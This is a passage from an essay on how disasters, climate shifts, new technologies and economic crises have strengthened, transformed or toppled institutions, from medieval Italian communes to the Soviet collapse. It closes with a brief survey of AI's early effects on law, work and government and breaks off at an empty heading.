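A disaster could help a regime survive where one person held both religious and political power. Between 1000 and 1300, many cities in northern and central Italy replaced their feudal rulers with *communes*, in which citizens elected officials and limited their powers. *Earthquakes, Religion, and Transition to Self-Government in Italian Cities* (Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, 2015) covers 121 cities in the region and finds that an earthquake made this change less likely in cities ruled by a bishop, but not in those ruled by a count or another secular lord.

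Belloc and colleagues attribute this to fear of God. Medieval Christians thought that earthquakes expressed divine anger, and a fourth-century bishop of Brescia had called it heresy to explain them by natural causes. After a tremor, people flocked to processions and prayers, which strengthened the authority of a ruler who also led the church. Tremors that people felt but that caused no damage had a similar effect, so poverty and destruction can hardly explain it. After earthquakes, church building also increased in the bishops' cities relative to the others.

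The comparison assumes that the two groups of cities would otherwise have moved towards self-government in parallel, but they may have differed in other ways. The authors also had to fill in some earthquakes that the surviving records may have missed. The religious explanation fits their evidence well but does not carry over easily to Egypt, where Chaney found no rise in his measure of popular religious feeling after bad floods.

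An earthquake gave the bishops only a little more time. Its effect disappeared within ten years, while growing trade, education and legal knowledge kept making citizens better able to govern themselves. To stop the communes permanently, a ruler would have had to stop those changes too.

Relief can also strengthen a ruler without help from religion. In *Storm Autocracies* (2022), Muhammad Habibur Rahman, Nejat Anbarci and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu found that island states became less democratic after severe storms. Their explanation, like Acemoglu and Robinson's, starts from the threat of rebellion. After a storm, the government hands out aid while tightening its control, and people who need the aid put up with the control. Islands suit this study because storms strike them at random and the effects can't spread across land borders. But islands are unusual in that many are small enough for a government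 to reach most of its people quickly. A large, poor country with bad roads might have neither the aid to give nor the means to tighten control.

### Civil war and the survival of leaders

Research on disasters and civil war has produced even less agreement. Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts (2008) studied 187 countries and other political units from 1950 to 2000 and found that disasters raised the risk of violent conflict, especially in poorer countries with high inequality, slow growth and regimes that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. Mariya Omelicheva (2011) found that disasters added little to the risk of political instability once she accounted for a country's existing weaknesses. Rune Slettebak (2012) found that countries hit by storms, floods and other weather disasters had a lower risk of civil war. He linked this to sociologists' long-standing observation that people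 often help one another after a disaster.

Nel and Righarts included earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, whereas Slettebak looked only at weather-related disasters. Large, poor countries record more disasters because they have more people exposed to hazards, and they have more civil wars for other reasons. A study's result can also depend on how well it separates the effect of disasters from those other causes.

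The definition of a dry year can affect the results. Edward Miguel and Shanker Satyanath, who later challenged the work on rain and democracy, wrote a 2004 paper with Ernest Sergenti arguing that poor rainfall raises the risk of civil conflict in Africa. Ciccone disputed this in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. The 2004 paper used the change in rainfall from one year to the next, and by that measure a normal year can look like a drought if the year before it was very wet.

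A leader can also lose office while the regime survives. Alejandro Quiroz Flores and Alastair Smith (2013) found that democratic leaders were much more likely to fall when a disaster killed many people, whereas the death toll made little difference to leaders who depended on a small group of supporters. Similarly, work on American elections, which Belloc and colleagues cite, finds that voters reward governments that spend effectively on disaster relief. An autocrat who lets people die is therefore less likely to lose office than an elected leader, and has less reason to prepare for disasters.

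### Disasters with different endings

The cyclone that struck East Pakistan in November 1970 killed several hundred thousand people. The military government, based a thousand miles away in the west, was slow to send help. An election was due within four weeks, and the Awami League, which demanded self-government for the east, won all but two of the province's directly elected seats. The army refused to hand over power and attacked the east in March 1971, and by December the province had become Bangladesh. The League had been popular before the storm and would probably have won without it. The government's neglect of the victims made the League's case for self-government more vivid, but the army's response to the election did more to break up the country.

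The earthquake that destroyed central Managua, Nicaragua, in December 1972 at first gave the Somoza family more power. Anastasio Somoza took charge of the emergency as head of the National Guard. His guardsmen looted the city, and his associates grew rich on foreign aid and rebuilding contracts. This turned many business owners and clergy against him, and some of them later supported the revolution that overthrew him in 1979. The earthquake alone did not bring him down, since more than six years of repression and fighting came in between.

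President Hamani Diori of Niger kept order until a drought reached its worst in 1973, according to an account cited by Aidt and Leon. Riots then broke out over evidence that he and his officials were profiting from diverted food aid, and the army overthrew him in 1974.

Mexico's ruling party had been in power for more than half a century when an earthquake killed thousands of people in Mexico City in September 1985. The government was slow to act, and residents dug out their neighbours themselves. Many then joined associations of people who had lost their homes and marched for new housing. The government took over damaged properties and rebuilt tens of thousands of homes, often for the tenants who had lived there. The party thus met the protesters' main demand without giving up national power, and it held the presidency until 2000. The associations survived, and some of their members later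 worked for the opposition, which won the city's first election for mayor in 1997.

Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in May 2008. The ruling generals obstructed foreign aid for weeks and went ahead with a referendum on a new constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, delaying the vote by only two weeks in the worst-hit areas. They announced that 92 per cent of voters had approved the constitution. The generals had crushed a protest movement led by monks the previous autumn, so little organised opposition remained to make use of the disaster. The army seized full control again in 2021. It also kept power after an earthquake killed thousands of people in March 2025, and it went on bombing its opponents during the rescue work.

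Governments handled relief badly in all these cases, so bad relief cannot explain why the results differed. Pakistan's generals faced an honest election almost immediately, while Myanmar's controlled the vote count. Somoza was strong enough to steal the aid, but he still needed the support of the business owners he had deprived of contracts. Mexico's government responded late, but it had the money to satisfy protesters with housing. These famous cases may also be unrepresentative, because historians remember a disaster for its politics mostly when something dramatic followed.

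### Fast relief and cheap repression

A regime could close the window of opportunity by delivering relief quickly or by suppressing protest cheaply. In the earlier example, relief that raised the farmer's income in the drought year from 60 to 80 would raise her cost of rebelling to 16, more than the 15 she hopes to gain. Better policing would serve the ruler just as well. If it raised the cost of rebelling from a fifth of her income to a third, she would lose 20 of her drought-year income of 60, so she would not rebel even though she was still hungry.

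Rulers therefore have less reason to provide relief when repression is easy. Nargis is a grim example, and Quiroz Flores and Smith's finding about deaths under autocrats suggests that it was not an isolated case. An order that had to serve its people's welfare would still send food, but one that aimed only to keep its rulers in power might not.

The African studies offer little direct evidence on how well relief and repression would work together. Aidt and Leon could not measure how much food aid or repression each government used, and most of the states in their sample were too poor to offer much relief. They argue that leaving out repression makes their estimate of the effect of riots too low, because governments that repress are less likely to democratise. The evidence that a dry year can lead to democratisation therefore comes mostly from governments that lacked the means to prevent it.

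A more capable regime could still fail at disaster relief. If it stopped every protest within an hour, it would lose the warning that riots give and would need another way to learn that food was not arriving. Its own agents might steal the aid, as Somoza's guardsmen did. Machines that followed orders could prevent this, but not theft by the person giving the orders. Relief also requires supplies from somewhere the disaster has not reached. Ptolemy III could buy grain from lands that did not depend on the Nile, but a world government would have no foreign harvest to buy, so it would have to store enough for a disaster that struck every region at once.

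## Climate shifts, resource depletion and collapse

Stored grain could feed an ancient state through one or two bad harvests, but not through fifty years of poor rain. When conditions change for that long, people must farm differently, move away or live in smaller numbers, and the institutions that taxed and governed them may fail. Writers have explained the end of several famous societies this way, and recent research supports some of these explanations better than others.

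### What counts as a collapse

*Collapse* here means that a society's governing institutions break down over a wide area, within a few generations, and nothing of similar scale replaces them. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter similarly described collapse as a rapid loss of social and political complexity. Butzer (2012), in *Collapse, environment, and society*, compared five Old World cases and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt.

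Institutions can survive heavy loss of life or a change of dynasty, so neither amounts to collapse by itself. Kings, courts and parishes carried on after the Black Death. When the Qing replaced the Ming as rulers of China in 1644, they kept much of the old bureaucracy and its entrance examinations. But if the founders of a frozen order wanted to keep one family in power, a change of dynasty might be as bad as a collapse.

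Migration can also resemble collapse, because both leave empty houses. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) discusses Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico that shrank during the ninth century. As the city emptied, other settlements in the same valley grew, including some in its driest parts, and the local language and religion lasted for centuries. This evidence counts against the view of some scholars that drought and war ended a civilisation there. Many of the city's people seem to have moved away as its rulers lost power.

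### How slow shocks do their damage

A drying climate is harder to recognize than an earthquake because it arrives as a series of bad years with some good ones mixed in. An official who blames each bad year on luck may be right several times before he is wrong. Meanwhile, the government spends its reserves on relief, so it has less left for each new dry year. The drought may also worsen other troubles, such as a quarrel over land or a war on the border.

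A fishery shows how a fixed rule can fail under a slow shock. Suppose that a lake can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, and that the stock S grows each year by

growth = r × S × (1 − S/1,000)

With r = 0.4, a stock of 600 tonnes grows by 96 tonnes a year. If the law lets crews catch exactly 96 tonnes a year, the stock stays at 600 indefinitely. If the water then warms and r falls by a tenth, to 0.36, the stock can grow by at most 90 tonnes a year, whatever its size, so a catch of 96 tonnes will eventually exhaust it.

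The stock shrinks by less than 10 tonnes in the first year. It is still 463 tonnes after twenty years but only 196 tonnes after forty, and in the forty-fourth year the crews cannot fill their quota. Until then the catch never changes, so an official who looked only at catches would see nothing wrong. Cutting the quota by 7 tonnes would stop the decline after twenty years, but after forty years the cut would have to be 40 tonnes.

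If the law had instead allowed crews to take 16 per cent of the stock each year, their catch would also have started at 96 tonnes. After the water warmed, the stock would have settled at about 556 tonnes and the annual catch at about 89 tonnes.

The example assumes that the warming is permanent, that growth depends only on the size of the stock, that no fish arrive from elsewhere, and that crews can catch scarce fish as easily as plentiful ones. In a real lake, crews would probably have to work harder each year, which would give some warning. Most importantly, the quota starts close to the most the lake could ever yield. A quota of 80 tonnes would have needed no amendment after the same change. Founders who want a rule to last can leave a margin for error, but they have to guess how large a change it must cover.

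### Drought and the Classic Maya

Between about 750 and 950, many Maya kingdoms in the southern lowlands of the Yucatán Peninsula broke up, and people left their cities. The Maya survived the collapse, and Maya farmers still work land in the region today. Some northern cities grew while the southern ones declined, even though the north was drier.

The most precise climate evidence comes from stalagmites, whose layers preserve chemical traces of the rain that dripped into a cave. In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) studied a stalagmite that recorded rainfall from 871 to 1021. They took about a dozen samples from each yearly layer, so they could tell a poor wet season from an ordinary dry season. This matters because maize depends on the wet season.

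The researchers found eight droughts in which the wet season was poor for at least three years running. The longest lasted thirteen years, from 929 to 942, whereas the longest in local records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten. The calendar dates could be wrong by about six years, but the lengths of the droughts are more certain because the researchers could count the layers.

The city of Uxmal, about 50 kilometres from the cave, stored rain in reservoirs and cisterns because it had no lakes or natural wells. Its last dated monument is from 907, in the middle of a cluster of three droughts. People may have stayed after monument building ended, and estimates for the end of the city's political system centre on about 950, soon after the thirteen-year drought.

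At Chichén Itzá, a larger city to the east, the older district declined during the same droughts, but a newer one flourished into the late 900s. James and colleagues suggest that its rulers could draw on tribute from a wide area, and that the city may have relied on trading maize for more durable goods from central Mexico. The climate also improved, with only three multi-year droughts between 942 and 1022, so rainfall may have helped the city as much as its rulers did. The city declined in the eleventh century, when other records from the region show a much longer drought.

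This is good evidence that drought put northern cities under strain, but weaker evidence that it ended any particular government. Archaeologists still disagree about when people built and left many of the sites. The stalagmite also begins too late to explain how the southern decline started. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (2023) uses a stalagmite from Belize to cover the earlier period. It reports severe drought between 700 and 800, and rainfall that became harder to predict from year to year. Farmers who plant before the rains can lose a crop when the rain comes at the wrong time, even if enough falls over the year.

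*Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* also lists overpopulation, deforestation and wars between cities as strains. Drought can devastate a population without bringing down its government. James and colleagues cite estimates that famines in colonial Yucatán reduced the Maya population by 20 to 50 per cent, but Spanish rule there continued.

### Norse Greenland

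Norse settlers from Iceland founded two groups of farms in Greenland at the end of the tenth century. According to *The dahliagram* (2023), their numbers peaked at no more than about 3,000. The climate began to cool after 1250 and cooled more sharply from 1400. The Western Settlement emptied between 1350 and 1400, and the last people left the Eastern Settlement around 1450.

The timing makes cold an obvious possible cause of the Norse collapse in Greenland, and it certainly made life harder. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (2018) describes longer winters, more summer sea ice and a rising sea that flooded fields near the coast. But the settlers also depended on selling walrus ivory and other Arctic goods to Europe. *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic* (2024) dates competition from the Russian city of Novgorod to the 1250s. In the early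 1260s Greenland submitted to the king of Norway, and an embargo began on foreign trade north and west of Bergen. The Norse may also have fought with the Thule Inuit, who were spreading south along the coast.

The diet of the Norse suggests that they did adapt, contrary to the popular story that they died out because they refused to change their habits. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, note that the Norse came to rely heavily on food from the sea. This protected them when crops failed but left them more exposed to the long cooling of the North Atlantic.

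Nobody knows what happened to the last Norse settlers in Greenland. The final written record of the colony concerns a wedding in 1408, and the couple later lived in Iceland. If others also sailed away, the colony ended partly through migration. A world government could lose a settlement in the same way, but if conditions worsened everywhere, its people would have nowhere to go.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the standard example of a society that destroyed itself. Polynesians reached it around 1250 and carved hundreds of giant statues. According to the "ecocide" theory, which Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) made famous, they multiplied to about 15,000 and cut down their forests. In this account, famine and war followed in the 1600s and killed most of the islanders, which would explain why Europeans in the 1700s estimated the population at only 1,500 to 3,000.

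A loss on that scale should be visible in the DNA of later generations. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed collapse but probably before the disasters of the 1860s. They simulated many possible population histories and checked which would produce similar genomes. The best match was a small population that grew slowly from the time of settlement, with no later crash. Histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the islanders survived the 1600s did not fit.

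This is strong evidence against the central claim of the ecocide theory, but a smaller population loss is harder to rule out. The genomes cannot show how many people lived on the island at any time, why they stopped carving statues, or how badly they damaged the land. The forest disappeared, probably because of human activity and the rats that came with the settlers, but the islanders seem to have found ways to live without it.

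The best-documented disaster in the island's history came later, from outside. In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to an estimated 110 people.

### The societies that did not collapse

These three places are famous partly because they seemed to end badly. The historian Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (2021) that research on climate and society has many biases. They reviewed 168 studies of Europe during the Little Ice Age, a cool period from roughly the thirteenth to the nineteenth century. Grist's *Did climate change cause societies to collapse* reports that 77 per cent of the studies emphasised catastrophe and only 10 per cent resilience. A researcher who studies only droughts that preceded a collapse cannot learn how often droughts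 lead to collapse.

Degroot and colleagues gathered examples of people who coped with past changes in climate. Kelley (2021), in *Positive Societal Response to Past Climate Variability Sets an Example for Today*, lists five ways they did so: using new opportunities, relying on resilient energy systems, trading, responding well to disasters and moving elsewhere. In the eastern Mediterranean under Roman rule, for instance, winters became wetter from the fifth century. The same change in climate hurt people elsewhere, but it made this region richer. Farmers grew more grain and grazed more animals, markets spread the surplus, and wealthy landowners paid for dams.

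Degroot's *Little Ice Age Lessons* reports that the team also looked for a direct link between climate and food prices. Prices in China, India and several parts of Europe showed no connection with decade-long trends in temperature or rainfall, and only a few years of extreme rain or drought stood out. The team cut this analysis from the published paper to save space. Some members also doubted it, and one had pointed out that prices do not always follow harvests.

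The count of studies does not prove that historians have exaggerated, since the Little Ice Age did bring famines. Degroot says he set out to find examples of resilience, so his cases cannot show how common it was. A list of collapsed societies cannot show this either.

### Why similar stress had different outcomes

Comparing many societies under stress is a better way to learn what protected them. Hoyer and colleagues have collected information on more than 150 past crises, with outcomes ranging from reform to civil war and collapse. They argue that three slow pressures make a society vulnerable: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few high positions, and a government running out of money. A drought that a united and solvent state could survive may then break such a society.

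Their clearest example compares Qing China in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the eighteenth century, officials used state granaries to feed people during droughts and floods, and these disasters caused little unrest. Similar disasters in the nineteenth century led to far more. By then farmland was scarce, corrupt officials had let the granaries decay, and thousands of educated men could not get government posts. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, led the Taiping rebellion, which was among the deadliest civil wars in history. Much about the country was the same in both periods, but in the nineteenth century Britain and other foreign powers were also putting pressure on the dynasty.

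The Ottoman Empire survived worse conditions. In the 1590s it suffered the most severe drought in its history during a long series of rebellions, and parts of the empire lost at least half their people between the 1580s and 1630s. Hoyer and colleagues credit its survival partly to irrigation and to systems for distributing food and water. They also point out that the deaths left more land and food for the survivors.

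The explanation is plausible, but Hoyer and colleagues have not yet measured how strong these effects are. A drought can itself empty the treasury, so financial weakness may result from the shock as well as being a reason the state could not handle it. Hoyer and colleagues also find that powerful people usually respond to a crisis by defending their privileges, which tends to make the crisis worse. A frozen order would probably share this fault if it was built partly to preserve those privileges.

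In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies*, the archaeologist Peter Peregrine compared 33 ancient societies before and after climate disasters. He tested whether societies cope better when local people take part in decisions, and whether they cope better when they enforce strict social norms. The results favoured participation. Hoyer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in 26 early Mesoamerican settlements, where places with more shared public infrastructure tended to prosper for longer. They also cite a 2020 paper in which Peregrine found that the cold period of the sixth century disrupted some societies much more than others.

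These samples are small, and archaeologists have to use remains such as plazas and palaces to infer how people made decisions. Still, the findings suggest that strict control is not necessarily the best protection against a changing climate. Participation may have helped because local people noticed problems early, or because they were more willing to maintain dams and canals they had helped to plan.

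### Whether frequent trouble makes people hardier

Riris and colleagues asked whether populations became better at coping if they suffered more often. They used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years, assuming that larger populations leave more datable material. They identified 154 *downturns*, periods when activity fell well below the expected trend. The median downturn lasted 98 years. Environmental causes accounted for 48 of the downturns, and 65 had no clear cause.

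For each downturn, the researchers measured how well the population resisted the initial fall and how much of the loss it had recovered by the end. Populations that had downturns more often tended to have smaller falls and better recoveries. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in recovery. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, which may mean that farming made people more vulnerable but also gave them more practice in coping. The researchers suggest that survivors learned about their land and passed the knowledge on, though they did not test this.

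The way they calculated frequency weakens the result:

frequency = (the downturn's place in the region's sequence ÷ its length in years) × 1,000

A region's fifth downturn gets a frequency score of 100 if it lasts 50 years but only 10 if it lasts 500. Shorter downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they may also be shallower because the population had less time to fall. Some of the link between frequency and resistance could come from this formula rather than from populations' experience of earlier downturns. The study also left out regions with no recorded downturns, which might have included the hardiest populations.

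Even if the link is real, it concerns populations, not the institutions that governed them. If a valley regained all its people under rulers who had overthrown the old ones, the radiocarbon record would still show a full recovery.

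## New technologies and economic change as causes of institutional change

People usually adopt a new technology because it helps them do something they already want to do, whereas they do not choose a drought. Rulers therefore often pay for inventions that later unsettle them. A bishop, for example, buys printed prayer books because they cost less than handwritten ones, but printing may later harm his church as other people find their own uses for it.

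Most institutions depend on some people being able to do what others cannot. A baron can defy his king while his castle walls hold, and a church can keep its teaching uniform more easily when books are rare. A new technology can change who is able to fight, communicate, produce goods or organise. A rule that depended on the earlier distribution of these abilities may then stop working, even though nobody set out to change it. An economic crisis can have a similar effect without any new technology, by taking away the income that keeps a government's supporters loyal.

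### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, notes that the Catholic Church was one of the largest early customers. It ordered religious books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates promising to reduce the punishment for sins. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, attacked the sale of indulgences. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers' pamphlets were cheap, easy to hide, and usually about eight pages long. Literate people often read them aloud to others who could not read.

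Rubin asked whether printing helped the Reformation succeed or merely arrived in cities that would have turned Protestant anyway. Simply comparing cities with and without a press is misleading, because printers settled in large towns and bishops' seats, where they found readers but the Church was also strong. Cities with a press were therefore, if anything, less likely to become Protestant.

To get around this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press by 1500, then tested whether the predicted presses were associated with later Protestantism. Gutenberg's associates kept their method of casting type secret for as long as they could, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby cities were more likely to have a press by 1500 than similar cities far away. Rubin adjusted for characteristics such as a city's size, whether it governed itself, and whether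 it had a university or a bishop, as well as its distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zurich. The method works only if being near Mainz affected a city's religion through printing alone.

| Date | Effect of a press on the chance of being Protestant, ordinary estimate | Effect estimated from distance to Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | Not distinguishable from zero | +52.1 points |
| 1560 | +9.4 points | +43.6 points |
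| 1600 | +11.0 points | +28.7 points |

Rubin thinks the ordinary estimates are too low because the Church's own demand drew presses to places that resisted reform. He also checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or was growing quickly. The version of the study he published in 2014 puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. But when he applied another statistical method to the same data, the results were weaker, and the effect for 1600 disappeared. Printing probably helped the early Reformation, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

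Printing's effect on institutions depended on competition between printers, not just on having a press in town. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied how many printers each city had and what they printed. They used the deaths of master printers as a source of chance variation, since a death often broke up a local agreement to limit competition and let new firms in. In a summary for the LSE, they report that book prices in a city fell by 25 per cent when another printer set up there. Protestant ideas spread more in German cities where several printers had been competing just before 1517, and those cities were more likely to pass laws establishing public schooling and poor relief. According to an earlier study, *Media, markets and institutional change*, competition mattered most where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords.

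Few of these printers were campaigners. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold 2017, an early draft) describes one who published a successful book by Luther in 1520 and, a few weeks later, the pope's condemnation of Luther. Printers who held city contracts were slower to print Protestant works, probably because they feared losing official business. A ruler was therefore in a much better position facing one printer who depended on him than five who did not. Venice stayed Catholic despite being one of Europe's greatest printing centres. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, question whether the German experience is a good guide to printing's effects elsewhere.

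### Gunpowder and the cost of war

From about 1400, cannon could destroy in hours a fortress that had once withstood a year-long siege. Italian engineers responded with thick earthen ramparts faced with brick, which could absorb cannon fire but cost enormous sums. Armies also had to train soldiers to use firearms, and it made little sense to dismiss them once trained, so war came to depend on cash.

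Small states suffered most. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, argue that these states could not afford the new defences alone and had to form alliances or merge. In an alliance, cities far from the border could leave the border cities to pay. A single large state could tax all its cities and had less border to defend for its size. If a square country's area quadruples, its border only doubles.

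Medieval kings had fought constantly too, without building strong states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain the difference with a model of two rulers who decide whether to take control of tax collection from local nobles. In an invented example, two kings each collect 100 a year, and the winner of a war takes both revenues. One king could raise his revenue to 150 through a reform that costs him 30, mostly to buy off his nobles, so in peacetime he would gain 20. If he expects a war that either side is equally likely to win, the reform raises his expected revenue only from 100 to 125, which is less than it costs, so he does not reform. But if the richer side has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the reform raises his expected revenue to 175 and leaves him 45 better off after the cost.

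His rival rules a more divided country, where the same reform would cost 80. Once the first king has reformed, the rival can expect only 75. Catching up would raise that to 150, but the gain of 75 is less than the cost, so he gives up on reform and becomes an easy target.

Gennaioli and Voth tested the model on 374 battles and found that money became more important to victory over time. Between 1500 and 1780, taxes per person relative to the urban wage rose about tenfold in England and fell slightly in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's revenue went from half of England's to a twentieth. Its assembly of nobles needed unanimity to pass reforms, and its neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795. Gennaioli and Voth acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of war, because rulers choose when to fight and those with strong states may fight more often.

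The new weapons favoured states that could raise money, but they did not favour one form of government. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, compared tax records from 12 states and found no significant overall difference between representative and authoritarian regimes. Under the pressure of war, representative regimes raised more in urban, commercial economies, and authoritarian ones raised more in rural economies. Karaman and Pamuk think that urban elites tended to cooperate with a central state, so organising them in a parliament helped the state raise revenue, whereas rural elites tended to obstruct it, so the state benefited when they were weak. Gunpowder could thus strengthen both the Dutch Republic and the Prussian monarchy.

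### Industrialisation and the vote

In 1830 the fast-growing cotton town of Manchester had no member of Parliament, while Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, had two. The Reform Act of 1832 corrected the worst of these cases and raised the British electorate from about 500,000 to about 800,000. Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to around 60 per cent of men, and an act in 1918 extended it to nearly all men and most women over 30. Industry had moved people and wealth to new places, but historians and economists disagree about why existing voters agreed to share the vote.

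Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Factories and crowded towns made it easier for workers to organise, and the vote was harder to take back than higher wages or poor relief. There is good evidence for this from Britain's 1832 Reform Act. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–31 were about twice as likely in parishes with threshing machines, which took away farm labourers' winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck then found that voters who lived near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

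Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a different explanation in 2004. Politicians could win over a small electorate by handing out favours, but with many voters they had to offer things that benefited everyone, such as sewers and clean water, which crowded industrial towns badly needed. Part of the elite could therefore gain by widening the vote even if nobody threatened the elite. This fits the growth of spending on public health in Victorian towns. A third explanation is competition between parties. It fits the reform of 1867 well, when Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a more generous reform than the one they had helped to defeat a year earlier. Different reforms during the century may have had different causes, so these explanations do not necessarily conflict.

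Other countries show how loosely industry and voting rights were connected. Otto von Bismarck gave all adult men the vote for the German parliament, partly because he expected loyal country people to outvote the liberals. Until 1918, Prussia, the largest German state, weighted votes by taxes paid in its own elections. In the steel town of Essen, the factory owner Krupp was at times the only voter in the top class and so chose a third of the town council. Women gained the vote in 1893 in New Zealand, which had little industry, but could not vote in national elections in highly industrial Switzerland until 1971.

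### What the Great Depression did to regimes

The slump that began in 1929 struck many countries at once, so their responses are easier to compare. Industrial output fell by roughly 40 per cent or more in the United States, Canada, Germany and Czechoslovakia. American voters replaced their president, and his successor greatly expanded the federal government without replacing the constitution. Canadians voted out their government at an ordinary election. In Germany the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, and Adolf Hitler dismantled the republic the next year.

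Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke (2013) studied 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. They found that several years of economic contraction helped the far right more than a single bad year did. The effect was strongest in countries with a short history of democracy, an existing extremist party and an electoral system that let small parties into parliament. Czechoslovakia does not fit the first condition well, because its democracy was as young as Germany's but lasted until Hitler broke the country up.

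The Great Depression endangered dictators as well as elected governments. Chile depended on exports of copper and nitrates, and when these collapsed, protests drove out the dictator Carlos Ibáñez in 1931. Elected civilian government returned the following year. In Argentina, the army had overthrown an elected president in 1930. The kind of regime that followed depended on who was ready to take over.

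Some of the damage came from the gold standard, a rule that governments would not change. It committed them to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold. To keep that promise in a slump, they had to keep interest rates high and cut spending while people were losing their jobs. Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that countries that abandoned gold early generally recovered sooner. Research by Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also links the German government's spending cuts and tax rises between 1930 and 1932 to higher Nazi votes in the areas they hurt most, so defending the gold standard may have helped to destroy Germany's constitution.

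### Did cheap oil end the Soviet Union?

Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's economic reforms after 1991, traced the Soviet collapse to 13 September 1985, when the Saudi oil minister announced a change of policy. Saudi Arabia then raised production, and the oil price roughly halved in 1986. Gaidar put the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year. The Soviet government needed that money to import grain for its cities, so it borrowed abroad, and when banks grew reluctant to lend, it turned to Western governments. In his view, this dependence made it very costly to hold Eastern Europe or the Baltic republics by force.

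Cheap oil alone does not appear to be enough to end a regime. Benjamin Smith (2004) studied 107 developing countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that oil price busts brought more protest to the biggest exporters but did not make their regimes significantly less durable. The Soviet Union also lasted more than five years after the price fell.

The Soviet economy had problems long before 1985. Western estimates put its growth at about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded in 1995 that Soviet growth after 1960 was the worst in the world once they allowed for the country's levels of investment and education. But slow growth does not usually bring down a superpower, and some regimes have survived much worse. Cuba lost about a third of its output after Soviet aid stopped, and its Communist Party stayed in power.

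Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich, who collected accounts from Soviet officials, blamed the reforms themselves. From 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev gave factory managers more freedom to raise wages while the state kept most prices fixed. People had more money but little to spend it on, and shops emptied. Gorbachev also took the party out of daily economic management, although its officials had made the planning system work. Competitive elections then brought leaders to power in the republics who could claim to speak for their own voters, and several withheld taxes from the central government.

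This explanation fits the timing better than oil does. Oil and stagnation help explain why Gorbachev wanted reform and had so little money when it went wrong, but not why he chose these reforms. China's Communist Party also freed much of its economy in the 1980s, but it used the army against protesters in 1989 and kept its monopoly on power. A more cautious Soviet leader might have cut living standards, jailed his critics and handed a poorer but intact state to his successor.

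### AI as a shock to present institutions

Advances in AI forced European Union lawmakers to revise a law before they had passed it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law classified systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT, a chatbot that people could use for many purposes, appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, and its first duties took effect in August 2025.

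Courts have mostly tried to fit AI into existing law. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the AI company Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not build a library of pirated copies. That September the company agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion. Also in June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cited invented cases could face contempt proceedings. In one claim before the court, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

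Evidence on how AI affects work is mixed. In an August 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Both may be right, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Even the American result falls far short of the change in bargaining power that followed the Black Death.

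AI has so far changed governments' paperwork more than their structure, as the licence renewals in Abu Dhabi and meeting minutes in Japan suggest. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister named an AI system as minister for public procurement, but his opponents disputed that this was constitutional, and human officials remained responsible for the contracts. These effects are small for a technology that has attracted so much attention, but it is still early. In the 1470s, printing had mostly given the Church cheaper books, and its larger effects came later.

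### Why rulers misjudge new technologies

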